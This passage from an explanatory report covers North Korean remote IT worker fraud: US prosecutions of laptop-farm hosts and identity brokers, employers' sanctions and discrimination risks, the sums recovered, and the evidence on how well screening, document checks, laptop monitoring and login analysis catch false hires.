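### Later applicants

North Koreans kept applying to KnowBe4 after the publicity. Jack said in TechTarget's *SecOps' new frontier in the remote work era* that one later vacancy drew 2,000 résumés in a week, and that any opening that draws more than 1,000 probably has a North Korean IT worker among the applicants. KnowBe4 wrote software to flag signs such as internet phone numbers. By February 2025, North Koreans sometimes made up most of the applicants for its remote developer jobs, according to *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee*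 (Grimes, 2025). The company rejects most suspected North Koreans without confirming who they are, so it cannot know how many honest applicants it has turned away.

KnowBe4 occasionally interviews a fake applicant to learn about new tactics. "Mario", supposedly born and raised in Dallas, spoke to Grimes and two colleagues for 45 minutes. He usually repeated each question, paused for 5 to 15 seconds and then gave an excellent answer, as if someone were looking it up. He agreed that Bill Gates still ran Microsoft and that visitors to Dallas should try the chicken at the "book repository", which is a museum about the Kennedy assassination. But he recognized a trick question about the Dallas Cowboys.

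Some of the other evidence was weaker. Grimes counted Mario's love of badminton against him. He also marked Mario wrong for saying 128-bit AES encryption keys would withstand a quantum computer, although the US standards agency NIST considers them adequate. The interviewers had decided beforehand that Mario was a fake, and Grimes admits they would otherwise have liked him in the first part of the call.

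Questions about Dallas also don't help much if the applicant can send someone else to the interview. The previous suspected North Korean KnowBe4 interviewed had a heavy Asian accent on the phone, but a capable Pakistani appeared on the Zoom call.

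## The US prosecutions and what they have achieved

A fake worker who is fired can apply somewhere else. Stopping the worker for good would take an arrest, but the people American police can arrest are mostly the helpers. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, counted more than 40 people charged by June 2026. Prosecutors charged another 14 that October.

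### The charges

Almost every case includes a charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Wire fraud means using electronic communications, such as an online job application or a video interview, to cheat someone out of money. Conspiracy means agreeing with others to do it, so a host can be guilty without speaking to the employer. Prosecutors count the wages as proceeds of the fraud even when the worker did the job.

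Aggravated identity theft is the use of a real person's identity while committing another serious crime, and it adds two years to the sentence. It does not cover an entirely invented persona. Money laundering applies when a helper hides the origin of the salary or sends it abroad.

Helpers rarely face charges of violating sanctions, although evading sanctions is the scheme's purpose. In January 2025 prosecutors in Florida indicted two North Koreans, Jin Sung-Il and Pak Jin-Song, and three helpers, the Americans Erick Prince and Emanuel Ashtor and the Mexican Pedro Alonso de los Reyes. According to the Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted*, all five face conspiracy charges for fraud, money laundering, false documents and damage to computers, but only Jin and Pak face a sanctions charge. The North Koreans in the St. Louis case also face a sanctions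 charge, according to the department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*.

Prosecutors probably charge hosts with fraud instead of sanctions violations because a criminal sanctions case requires proof that the defendant knowingly broke the law, and many hosts can deny knowing that the workers were North Korean. They have more difficulty denying the fraud after logging in to a stranger's work laptop. But this does not explain the charges against Kejia Wang, who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, met a former classmate about the scheme and knew that the classmate was from North Korea. Wang pleaded guilty to conspiracies to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. He had an agreement with prosecutors, so the choice of charges may have been part of the bargain.

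### Why facilitators go to prison and workers do not

The workers and their managers live mostly in China and Russia, where American police cannot arrest them. Indictments in Missouri, Massachusetts, Georgia, Florida and Ohio charge 38 people from or based in North Korea, China and Taiwan, and the announcements of those cases report no arrests among them. Eight of the 38 are Wang's co-defendants, and the State Department offers up to $5 million for information about those eight that helps disrupt North Korea's finances.

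In March 2024 the Justice Department and the FBI started the "DPRK RevGen: Domestic Enabler Initiative", which prioritizes finding and closing laptop farms in the United States and prosecuting the people who run them.

Police have caught a few facilitators abroad. Polish authorities arrested Oleksandr Didenko, the Ukrainian identity broker, in 2024 and extradited him that December. Police in the Netherlands arrested Alonso de los Reyes in January 2025, but he was still awaiting extradition sixteen months later.

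The table gives the main cases, with the figures from official releases.

| Defendant | Role | Identities used | Companies deceived | Workers' revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Hosted laptops in Arizona and handled pay | 68 stolen | 309 in the US, 2 elsewhere | Over $17 million | 102 months, July 2025 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold and rented out identities, paid hosts | Up to 871 | 40 | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | 60 months, February 2026 |
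| Kejia Wang | Managed at least five hosts | Over 80 stolen | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 months, April 2026 |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops in New Jersey | Same case as Kejia Wang | Same case | Same case | 92 months, April 2026 |
| Erick Prince | Supplied workers through his company, hosted laptops | Not stated | At least 64 | Over $943,000 | 18 months, May 2026 |
| Emanuel Ashtor | Accused of hosting laptops in North Carolina | Same case as Prince | Same case | Same case | Awaiting trial in May 2026 |
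| Jin Sung-Il, Pak Jin-Song | Accused of being the IT workers | Same case as Prince | Same case | Same case | Fugitives in May 2026 |
| Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar, Alexander Travis | Lent their own identities, hosted laptops | Their own | Not stated | About $1.28 million | Pleaded guilty, November 2025 |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo | Accused of hosting laptops | Not stated | Over 70 | About $3 million | Arrested, October 2026 |

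The number of companies is a poor guide to how much each one lost. In the Florida case, ten companies paid at least $866,255, about 92% of the total that prosecutors later gave for all 64 or more companies. The others either paid very little or paid sums that investigators had not traced.

Prosecutors call Didenko's 871 identities "proxy identities" but do not define the term. The Justice Department announced his guilty plea together with those of Prince and the three men in Georgia, and said the five had together compromised the identities of "more than 18" Americans. Most of the 871 identities may therefore have belonged to foreigners or been invented.

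### Christina Chapman's house in Arizona

Chapman's case involved more money than any other in the table. The IRS, the US tax agency, investigated it with the FBI and published the fullest official account, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

Companies that thought they had hired Americans sent laptops to Chapman's home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The workers had chosen some of these employers in advance and saved their job advertisements. They got jobs connected with a top-five television network, a Silicon Valley technology company, an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a luxury retailer. They also applied to two US government agencies, mostly without success.

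Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had organised them, with notes naming the company and identity for each. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* includes an official photograph of some of the labelled machines. A host with that many laptops needs a system, because a worker connected to the wrong one could log in under the wrong name. The notes would also have given investigators a list of employers and stolen identities.

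Chapman sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad from Arizona, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. It is unclear why. A worker who has the laptop does not need to control it remotely, but has to find another way to make it appear to be in the United States.

Chapman also handled the wages. She forged payroll cheques in the stolen names, received employers' direct deposits in her own accounts, and transferred the money overseas. Much of the income appeared in the tax and social security records of the people whose identities had been stolen.

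Her farm was linked to Didenko's business. In late 2023 one of Didenko's customers asked him to send Chapman a computer, and he did, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ lauds series of gains against North Korean IT worker scheme*. The two cases may therefore count some of the same employers, so their totals can't safely be added.

Police arrested Chapman in May 2024, and she pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. Shortly before Chapman's sentencing, Gerut (2025) reported her claim that she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly. Chapman may not have known which country the workers came from, but she probably knew that something was wrong, because she forged cheques in other people's names.

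On 24 July 2025 Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,556 meant for the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850.

### The two nationwide announcements of 2025

On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. It also announced the arrest of Zhenxing Wang, the plea agreement with Kejia Wang, and the indictment of four North Koreans for the cryptocurrency thefts in Atlanta and Serbia. Investigators had seized about 200 computers, 21 websites and 29 bank and payment accounts.

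The total of 29 searches combines 21 in June 2025 with eight in October 2024, which were part of the Wang investigation. The total of 21 seized websites likewise combines 17 from June 2025 with four from the previous October. The June 2025 round of searches was still the largest up to then, but it was smaller than the combined total suggests.

The seized accounts held only "tens of thousands of dollars" in total by the time investigators froze them, because wages had passed through accounts like these on their way abroad.

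In November 2025 prosecutors announced five guilty pleas, including those of Didenko and Prince. The other three defendants, Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis, lent their names to workers they knew were outside the United States, hosted the laptops and helped the workers pass employers' checks. Travis and Salazar took drug tests for them. Travis, who was serving in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,397, while Salazar earned about $4,500 and Phagnasay about $3,450.

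The department said the five defendants' schemes had earned North Korea more than $2.2 million. The Georgia and Florida cases account for all of that, so the total appears to leave out the wages of Didenko's customers.

The Justice Department also announced that it was seeking to keep more than $15 million in seized cryptocurrency. This was by far the largest sum in the announcement, but it came from thefts by the military hacking group APT38, not from IT workers' wages. Counting it as money recovered from the remote-work scheme would greatly overstate what prosecutors have achieved.

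### The sentences of 2026

Most of the prison terms came in the first half of 2026. The first large case to end was Didenko's, in February, when a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison. From 2021 he ran Upworksell.com, a website where IT workers bought or rented identities for use on freelance platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, he also paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers, and gave his customers access to money transfer services so they did not have to open an American bank account in person. Prosecutors seized the website in May 2024 and redirected its visitors to the FBI.

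Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang received 108 and 92 months in prison in April. Prince received 18 months in May, the same sentence as Matthew Knoot, who ran the Nashville laptop farm. The U.S. Department of Justice described Prince's and Knoot's sentences as the seventh and eighth of American laptop hosts in five months.

Prince's term was short for a scheme that had reached at least 64 companies. The releases do not include the judges' reasoning, but federal sentences for fraud depend heavily on the money involved, and the Wang group earned more than five times as much. Zhenxing Wang had also hosted the laptop through which somebody took military files from a defence contractor. Didenko's customers earned less than the Wang group, but unlike Prince, he had pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, which carries an extra two years.

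### Ohio and Texas, October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an Ohio indictment of 14 people. Agents had arrested two Americans, Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Pena Carrillo of Texas. Ten of the others are based in China, and the court is keeping two names secret. Prosecutors accuse the group of placing IT workers at more than 70 companies in health care, communications, retail, manufacturing and other industries from 2019 until about July 2025. Greig reports that the two Americans' alleged part in the scheme continued into 2026.

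Much of the indictment concerns another American, who allegedly ran a shell company for the scheme, recruited Bostelle, received laptops, sent packages to China and passed on the workers' pay. Prosecutors have not charged this person, and the department did not explain why.

The same announcement covered September's searches of more than 40 homes in Texas. About 100 of the 187 devices came from north Texas. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) and *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026) link the Texas operation to the $3 million in revenue, but that figure comes from the Ohio indictment. Prosecutors have not published an estimate of the Texas farms' earnings.

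The prosecutions have also not established how many of the homes were laptop farms. The national announcement calls them "known" or "suspected" farms, while the U.S. Department of Justice office in northern Texas described all of them as having operated as farms. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on until charges or court papers give details of each address.

### What an employer risks by paying a North Korean

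A company can break US sanctions by paying a North Korean developer even if it did not know who the developer was. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew, a standard called *strict liability*, as Welling, Shaheen and colleagues explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Holland & Knight client alert.

OFAC can respond with anything from a warning letter to a fine. The Justice Department could in theory go further and bring criminal charges, or offer a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a company avoids trial by meeting certain conditions. Export control law may also apply if the worker had access to restricted technology. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) therefore advises companies to check whether a suspicious user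 could access such technology.

Neither agency appears to have penalised a company that hired one of these workers by mistake. Fisch and colleagues found no such action up to June 2026, and Welling and colleagues, writing in August, cite none. Officials have consistently described the employers as victims. They have a practical reason to do so, because investigators rely on employers for laptops, delivery addresses and payroll records, and a company that expected a fine might dismiss the worker without telling anyone.

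Fisch and colleagues nevertheless warn that a company could face criminal charges if a poor compliance programme led to the hire. Law firms have an interest in stressing this risk, since they sell advice on avoiding it. For employers deceived despite reasonable checks, the cost of investigating and repairing their systems has so far been a much bigger problem than sanctions penalties.

The legal position gets worse once an employer suspects that a worker is working for North Korea, because it can no longer claim ignorance if it pays them. State law may require it to pay a dismissed worker's final wages by a deadline, while sanctions law generally forbids payments to anyone working for North Korea. Welling and colleagues suggest that employers take legal advice before paying and consider blocking the money or holding it in escrow. They also expect some workers to use wage laws as leverage,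 or to present an extortion demand as a claim for severance pay.

Employers can also break the law in how they screen for North Korean workers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars them from rejecting or investigating people because of race or national origin, and immigration law restricts what they can demand to check someone's right to work. An employer that runs extra checks only on applicants with Asian names or accents could face a discrimination claim even if North Koreans are applying. Welling and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar jobs and recording objective reasons for any action, such as conflicting addresses or unauthorised remote access software.

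The FBI suggests that requiring a US passport can make things harder for North Korean IT workers. But Welling and colleagues warn employers not to insist on a particular document for the I-9 form, or to ask for more documents than it requires. An employer might be able to ask for a US passport in a separate identity check, but it would still need a legal basis for excluding everyone without one, since many people who may lawfully work in the United States are not citizens.

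### How much money the government has recovered

The sums in the main IT worker cases are small, and courts have often ordered more than the government is known to have collected.

| Case | Ordered, agreed or sought | Known to have been seized or received |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman | About $461,000 | Not stated |
| Didenko | Over $1.4 million | About $181,000 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | $600,000 | $400,000 |
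| Prince and Knoot | About $104,000 | Not stated |
| Civil complaint over an "illegal employment scheme", June 2025 | Over $7.74 million | Not stated |

The amount seized from Didenko and his co-conspirators is uncertain. Prosecutors put it at more than $570,000 in November 2025 but at about $181,000 in the February 2026 release, which did not explain the difference.

These sums total about $10.3 million, three-quarters of it from the civil complaint. That is about 4% of the lowest estimate of the scheme's annual revenue, $250 million, and just over 1% of the highest, $800 million. Because the cases cover several years, the sums are an even smaller share of the scheme's revenue over the same period.

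Employers get back even less. The Wang scheme cost them at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses, but the court ordered Kejia Wang to pay $29,236 in restitution.

The prosecutions also cover only a small part of the scheme. The cases in the table, Knoot's farm and the $88 million that prosecutors attribute to the St. Louis defendants add up to roughly $116 million over several years, which is less than half the lowest estimate for one year. Unless the estimates are far too high, most of the revenue must have come through helpers whom prosecutors have not charged.

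Searches may hurt the scheme more than forfeiture because they cut off future wages. If each of the 187 devices from Texas had represented a job paying $100,000 a year, the searches would have cost North Korea nearly $19 million a year. The true figure must be lower, since some of the devices were KVMs. A worker who loses a job this way can also look for another with a new host.

### Has the scheme shrunk?

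No published estimate covers enough time to show whether the long prison sentences have reduced revenue from the IT workers. The latest estimates are for 2024, before courts imposed those sentences, so the sentences cannot explain the modest fall in revenue that the MSMT estimated for that year.

Other indicators point to growth, but they are hard to interpret. Welling and colleagues cite unnamed threat intelligence groups for a 220% rise in infiltrated companies over twelve months, though this may partly reflect employers getting better at finding cases. The number of homes searched has also grown, which could mean more laptop farms, smaller farms or better detective work.

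There is better evidence that the scheme has adapted. The FBI links the workers' growing use of facilitators to law enforcement and improved detection by companies. Facilitators also let the workers hold more jobs at once, so a tactic adopted to avoid the police may increase their income. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the workers were already looking for people abroad to do interviews for them before any of the sentences in the table.

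The threat of prison applies mainly to the hosts, and the Texas searches suggest that it has not deterred enough of them. Agents found 187 devices in those searches, five months after the Wangs were sentenced to a combined 200 months in prison. The Ohio scheme allegedly continued for at least a year after Chapman's arrest. But nobody knows how many people turned down an offer because they had read about these cases. A host who believes the recruiter's cover story also has no reason to think Chapman's sentence is relevant.

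If the prison sentences deter people from hosting, recruiters should have to pay hosts more. Most of the fees in the court papers date from before July 2025, when Chapman became the first host in the table to go to prison, so they cannot show whether fees have risen since.

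## How employers detect false hires, and how well it works

The police can rarely arrest the IT workers themselves, so keeping them out depends mostly on employers. An employer can prevent any access by rejecting a false applicant, but has little evidence at that stage. The laptop and login records provide much better evidence, but only after the person has started work and gained access.

### Screening applications

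Screening software compares each new application with earlier ones that the employer knows or suspects were fake. In Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, describes an AI model that looks for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications, and inconsistent locations. Staff then check what the model flags.

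One small clue is the phone number. North Korean IT workers tend to put a plus sign in front of theirs, which most Americans do not, according to Fortune (2025). Some workers list past employers that never existed, or that exist only as a registered business with someone ready to confirm that the applicant worked there.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reports that Amazon's tally of these attempts roughly doubled in the year to December 2026. The count seems to start in April 2024, and HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) says the earlier total included attempts to get in through contractors. During 2025 the attempts grew by an average of 27% a quarter. At that pace Amazon would have counted more than 3,000 new attempts in the following year, but it counted about 2,100.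 The workers may have lost interest in Amazon or become better at avoiding detection by its model. The tally can't show which, because it includes only the applications Amazon recognised. ITPro reported in December 2025 that at least one worker had got through.

The applications have also changed. In a post quoted in KnowBe4's *Amazon Warns of Fraudulent North Korean Job Applicants*, Schmidt said the claimed degrees had shifted from East Asian universities to colleges in American states without income tax, and then to California and New York. Amazon looks for degrees in subjects that the college does not teach and for dates that do not fit the academic year. A year later another Amazon security executive, CJ Moses, told DiMolfetta that applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. An AI model can also correct the subject and date errors that Amazon looks for.

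*Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports figures from Endorsed, a San Francisco start-up that screens job applicants for employers. Endorsed found patterns associated with North Korean IT workers in 11% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2024. The share was 44% a year later and 47% in the latest quarter. The figures count applications that Endorsed's own system rated medium or high risk, and nobody has confirmed that North Koreans sent them. Endorsed also has a commercial interest in high figures because it sells the screening. Even so, a change in how the company counts probably doesn't explain all of a fourfold rise in one year.

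Endorsed's suspects most often claim to live in Texas, which has no state income tax, although Schmidt had described a move away from colleges in such states. The workers may send different applications to Amazon, or the two companies' systems may flag different things. Either way, if an employer copies another company's list of warning signs, the list may be out of date or may not match the applications that employer receives.

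Smaller employers have fewer fake applicants to learn from, so a clinic that hires one remote bookkeeper a year cannot build a detection model like Amazon's. Okta found that only half of the organisations in its sample of IT worker activity were technology companies, and 27% were outside the United States.

### False alarms

A screen that catches most false applicants can still flag more honest applicants than false ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company, 100 of them under false identities, and the company's screen catches 90% of the false applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The screen flags 90 false applicants, misses ten, and flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. More than two-thirds of the people it flags are therefore honest.

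The result is very different if false applicants are common. If 47% of the 10,000 were false, in line with Endorsed's figure for remote IT jobs, the same screen would flag 4,230 false applicants and 106 honest ones. Nearly every flag would be correct, but the screen would miss 470 false applicants. An employer that tests its software on a developer vacancy with many false applicants, then uses it for all its hiring, should expect far more false alarms per real case in other jobs.

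Screening for suspicious traits also flags some groups of honest applicants more than others. Someone who grew up abroad is more likely to write a phone number with a plus sign. Sai, a common name in southern India, is among the first names Endorsed sees most often in suspicious applications, along with Michael, David and Kevin. An employer that filtered on the name would turn away many honest Indian applicants and could face a discrimination claim. David Head, Endorsed's chief executive, told Gerut that even several such traits should not make an applicant suspicious on their own, because the North Korean workers choose common names, cities and colleges to blend in.

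The FBI warns against relying on "ban lists" of names that IT workers have used. A worker can switch names as soon as employers recognise one, but the name's real owner has to keep using it. If the companies in the Nashville case had circulated the name "Andrew M.", the real Andrew M. could have lost job offers.

Socure, an identity-verification company, publicised its interview with a suspected North Korean IT worker called "Anthony" partly to warn other employers and partly to discourage hiring rules so strict that they shut out real job seekers, according to Fortune (2025).

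### Background checks, E-Verify and identity documents

Background checks and E-Verify test the name and details that the applicant supplies. They can catch an invented identity, but a stolen one passes both, as it did at KnowBe4. The FBI says only that requiring E-Verify, a US passport, several forms of identification or live verification can "raise friction" for IT workers, and the cases support that limited claim.

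Employers can also examine the identity card itself, because a forger who uses a real person's details still has to change the photograph. The best published examples come from *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, an account of investigations by Huntress, a security company that monitors other firms' computers. In 2026, Huntress helped identify five people as likely North Korean IT workers. They held medical, sales and marketing roles as well as IT jobs, so an employer that checked only its developers would have missed some of them.

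Three of the five worked for an Australian organisation in health care and presented themselves as Chinese. Huntress found identity cards, passports and electricity bills in two of their online storage accounts. Each set looked legitimate at first glance, but the two sets together did not:

- Shenzhen had issued both passports, one day apart.
- The same police station had issued both identity cards, with identical validity dates.
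- Both people supposedly lived on the same street.
- Somebody had photographed the two passports eight minutes apart, on the same model of iPhone, with the clock set to UTC+3. Shenzhen is five hours ahead of that.
- Both appeared to have sent a picture of the back of the same card, with the same damage.
- The electricity bills contained the non-words "dlutter" and "hassic" and links to a power company in Arizona.

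An employer could have spotted the bills without reading Chinese. Someone would have had to compare the two personnel files to find the other clues, and a recruiter handling one applicant has no reason to do that. A more careful forger would also leave fewer clues. Nisos found that the cell it infiltrated scrubbed the metadata from its documents, which would have removed the camera model, the clock setting and the time of each photograph.

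Another of Huntress's five cases, a sales or marketing employee, had American papers with valid identification numbers and an altered photograph. The name, date of birth and place on the driving licence matched a man whose police mugshot was online, but the face was different. The signatures appeared to be digital overlays. A web search for the name might have exposed the false identity before the first day of work, but only because the real man had been arrested.

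Huntress suggests asking new employees to have their identity documents notarised. A notary would see the physical card and the person holding it, so an altered scan would no longer be enough. The worker would need either a good physical forgery and somebody who resembled the photo, or the identity's real owner to agree to appear in person.

### Seeing the applicant live

A live check is meant to confirm that the applicant is the person on the identity document. An employer can compare the applicant's face with the card on a video call, send the applicant to a drug-testing laboratory, take fingerprints or ask for a meeting. The FBI reports that North Korean IT workers now pay Americans to take nearly all of these checks for them. The stand-ins appear on camera, join interviews and meetings, verify false identities, give urine samples and submit fingerprints.

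Even if these checks all return correct results, the employer does not learn whether the person checked will do the job, because a stand-in can leave after the last check.

A video call after hiring can also mislead the employer about where the employee is, even when the employee joins from the company's laptop. On one of Huntress's machines, somebody had plugged in a capture card, a small adapter that takes a video signal from another device. Windows registered it as a webcam, so Zoom could show pictures from a camera anywhere in the world as if they came from the room where the laptop was. In that case the employer had also noticed that the employee avoided appearing on camera and refused to show the room. Some honest people also refuse to show their room, for privacy or because it is untidy, so a refusal is only a reason to look further.

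Interview questions have the same problem as the video. An interviewer might ask the applicant to insult Kim Jong Un, because North Korean IT workers are under constant surveillance and, as Fortune explains, would be severely punished for doing so. But a paid interviewee from Pakistan could insult him without fear. A refusal wouldn't prove much either, since many honest applicants would object to the request.

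Repeating the check later makes substitution harder. If the employer checks that the same person attends the interview, shows the documents, collects the laptop and joins unannounced calls months later, one stand-in has to do all of this and know enough about the job to discuss it. Some teams already try to hire such a stand-in, as in the $1,500-a-month pitch that Flare found. But a stand-in who has to be available every day costs more than one hired for a single interview, and can be harder to control.

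### Controlling where the laptop goes

Sending the laptop only to the address on the application tests whether the new employee can receive a parcel there. This check fails when a facilitator lends their identity and hosts the laptop at home, because the facilitator lives at that address.

The laptop can also move after delivery. Huntress reconstructed one such move using a laptop from a financial services company. The company's IT contractor set it up on 24 July 2026, and the new employee's account was in use by 27 July, when the laptop had probably arrived. Early on 31 July the laptop connected to a travel router and stayed connected for hours, apparently while somebody took the laptop elsewhere. About twelve and a half hours later it joined a home wireless network called "Pickle_Rick". Within another four and a half hours somebody had attached a PiKVM, a common KVM-over-IP device. The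 laptop then switched to a network cable and never used wireless again, which led Huntress to suspect a laptop farm.

A courier's record of a successful delivery would have shown none of this. An employer can check afterwards whether the laptop is still near the declared address, but internet addresses give only a rough location, so a laptop farm in the same city would pass. Requiring the new hire to collect the laptop in person and pass an identity check adds another obstacle, but it has the same limits as any other check on a document and its holder.

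### Monitoring the laptop

Once the laptop is in use, the employer can check the laptop's own records instead of relying on what the worker submits. At the financial services company, Windows recorded the PiKVM by name on the first evening, both as a new device and as an audio output. Nobody was looking at these records then. The employee had only just started, so the company had not yet installed Huntress's monitoring software. It installed the software about a week later, after another security vendor warned it about the employee.

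Huntress then searched its other customers' machines for the same two devices, the PiKVM and the capture card, and found the sales employee with the altered identity papers, who had been onboarded thirteen days earlier. This is one of the more encouraging results in the published cases because the search did not depend on suspecting the employee. On the laptop, Huntress also found browser extensions for translation and English pronunciation, recurring Zoom links with their passwords on a public code-sharing site, and VDO.Ninja, which it thinks somebody used to capture the screen.

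ReliaQuest recommends that employers limit USB devices and block remote-control programs. But it also found that the workers quickly adapt by renaming their tools, so searching for familiar names will mostly catch careless or uninformed workers. Amazon caught one imposter through a barely noticeable delay in a laptop's keystroke data, according to HR Grapevine. Workers can't easily hide this delay because it comes from the distance each keystroke has to travel.

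Software that looks for malware is less useful. It raised the alarm at KnowBe4, but most IT workers install none.

Behaviour can also reveal one person managing several personas. DTEX's *Inside the DPRK* recommends an alert when somebody uses three or more identities to log in to websites from one work computer. DTEX often saw more than four in its North Korean cases. Some of the workers used the employer's laptop to open bank accounts in other names, because its American location helped them get past the bank's checks.

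DTEX rates this alert as high in *recall* (the share of real cases it catches) and moderate in *precision* (the share of alerts that are right), but gives no percentages for either. In the calculation with 10,000 applicants, the screen's recall is 90% and its precision only 31%. A developer testing a website with several dummy accounts could easily set off DTEX's alert, so somebody has to look at the names before drawing conclusions.

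### Checking locations and working hours

Employers can check login records to see whether an employee connects from plausible places at plausible times. The Australian employer became suspicious partly because three employees kept connecting through Astrill, a commercial VPN that researchers have linked to North Korean IT workers. Huntress examined six months of records and found a combination of services that few ordinary employees use. Besides Astrill, all three used IPRoyal, which sells access to other internet addresses, and a hosting company that Dutch investigators appear to have raided.

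The working hours were less conclusive. Under half of each account's activity fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea. But Huntress points out that this is also during the working day in Australia and China, where an honest employee might have been. The low share of activity in business hours is better evidence than the peak, although people with children or a second job can also work unusual hours.

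Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* covers a faster detection, described by LevelBlue, another security company. A Western company hired the worker on 15 August 2025 to work with sensitive data in Salesforce, a customer-records system. On 21 August, the company's monitoring software issued a serious alert about a login through the Astrill VPN from an unmanaged device that appeared to be in St. Louis, Missouri. The company closed the account on 25 August, ten days after the hire.

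Oddly, the software had treated logins from China as normal for this employee, and it raised the alarm only when the worker appeared to move to Missouri. If the worker had claimed to live in the United States, comparing the login location with the home address could have raised suspicion on the first day. A worker who had used one laptop farm in Missouri from the start would have shown no change in location for the software to detect.

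LevelBlue and Huntress disagree about how much the use of Astrill, a VPN, proves. LevelBlue's researchers treat it as a strong sign of North Korean activity, partly because Astrill can get through China's internet controls. Huntress warns that treating the use of any VPN as sufficient evidence produces false alarms. Huntress's position is safer for an employer with staff in China, who may choose Astrill to get through those controls.

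### Limiting what a new account can open

Access limits reduce the damage when every other check has failed, but they do not identify false hires. Material Security, which monitors companies' email and files, looked at four organisations where a suspected IT worker had reached onboarding within the previous 30 days. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) describes what those organisations held.

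| Organisation | Sensitive files | Who could open them |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 15 million source-code files and 130,000 with bank details | Almost nobody except the owners |
| Second | Around 400,000 with Social Security numbers and 345,000 with bank details | Any employee or anyone with a link, for 68% and 71% of them |
| Third | About 14 million source-code files | Anyone with the address, for roughly 1,900 of them |
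| Fourth | About 1.5 million source-code files, plus private cryptographic keys | People other than the owners, for 21% of financial and 17% of credit-card files |

There is no report that any of the suspects opened these files. But a false hire at the second organisation could have read hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers with an ordinary login. That difference from the first organisation matters more than whether an interview is good or mediocre.

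Material advises employers to work out in advance what each role can access, and to review the permissions, connected apps and activity of any suspect who already has an account. Limiting access slows developers down if they have to request every file. The limits also weaken as an employee earns trust, as happened in the Atlanta cryptocurrency theft.

### How many get through

Material also came closest to counting suspected personas across the whole hiring process. Over one year it identified 2,429 that contacted the organisations it monitors. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or later stage, and 27 reached onboarding.

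| Stage | Personas | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Made contact | 2,429 | |
| Reached an interview or later | 1,100 | 45% |
| Reached onboarding | 27 | 2.5% |

On these figures, early screening stopped just over half of the suspects, and the interview and later steps stopped nearly all the rest. About one in 90 suspects, 27 in all, reached onboarding. Material counts offer letters, background checks and equipment requests as onboarding, so some of the 27 may never have received a password.

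The count omits every persona that nobody recognised as fake. Those personas probably had older accounts, cleaner documents or a willing American helping them, and so were the most likely to get hired. The true share that reaches onboarding could therefore be well above one in 90. Some of the suspects may also have been honest applicants, which would distort the figures less predictably.

Zorz reports that 41% of the personas appeared at more than one organisation, and one appeared at 19. Of the 27 that reached onboarding, 18 were applying elsewhere at the same time, including one that was completing paperwork at one company while pursuing jobs at seven others. If Material recognises personas partly because they recur, it will miss more of the personas that are used only once.

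The risk looks higher per organisation than per persona. In the latest 30 days, 232 suspects contacted 99 organisations. At least one suspect reached an interview or offer at 42 of them, and at least one reached onboarding at four. Four in 99 is a lot for one month, but the sample is small because it covers only that month and one company's customers.

A survey by HYPR, which sells identity verification, gives a far worse result than Material's one in 90, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. *Most Fraudulent Hires Receive Credentials Before Detection* (Coker, 2026) reports that fraudulent candidates got through screening and started work in 42% of cases, according to 500 American human resources executives. The survey covers all candidate fraud, not just North Koreans. It also relies on what executives know about, and they are likely to remember someone they hired by mistake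 and to forget, or never hear of, the hundreds of applicants their software rejected.

HYPR also found that false hires had access for an average of 5.73 days before discovery. Employers caught 3% on the first day, 32% within three days, 45% after four to six days and the remaining 20% within three weeks. These figures add up to 100%, so they include nobody who lasted longer than three weeks. Yet IT workers in the St. Louis indictment held jobs for more than two years. The average describes only false hires whom employers caught quickly, and someone who has passed the first month may still be a false hire.

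HYPR also found that human instinct identified 68% of the fraudulent candidates whom employers caught during hiring. This result fits the detailed cases better. The Australian employer, for example, was suspicious before Huntress arrived. Recruiters may deserve credit for this, but prejudice about accents and names also influences instinct, and nobody knows how many honest candidates employers rejected because of it.

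### Why several checks may work like one

Employers often add more checks to make up for the weakness of each one. If three checks were independent and each caught 70% of false applicants, together they would let through only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

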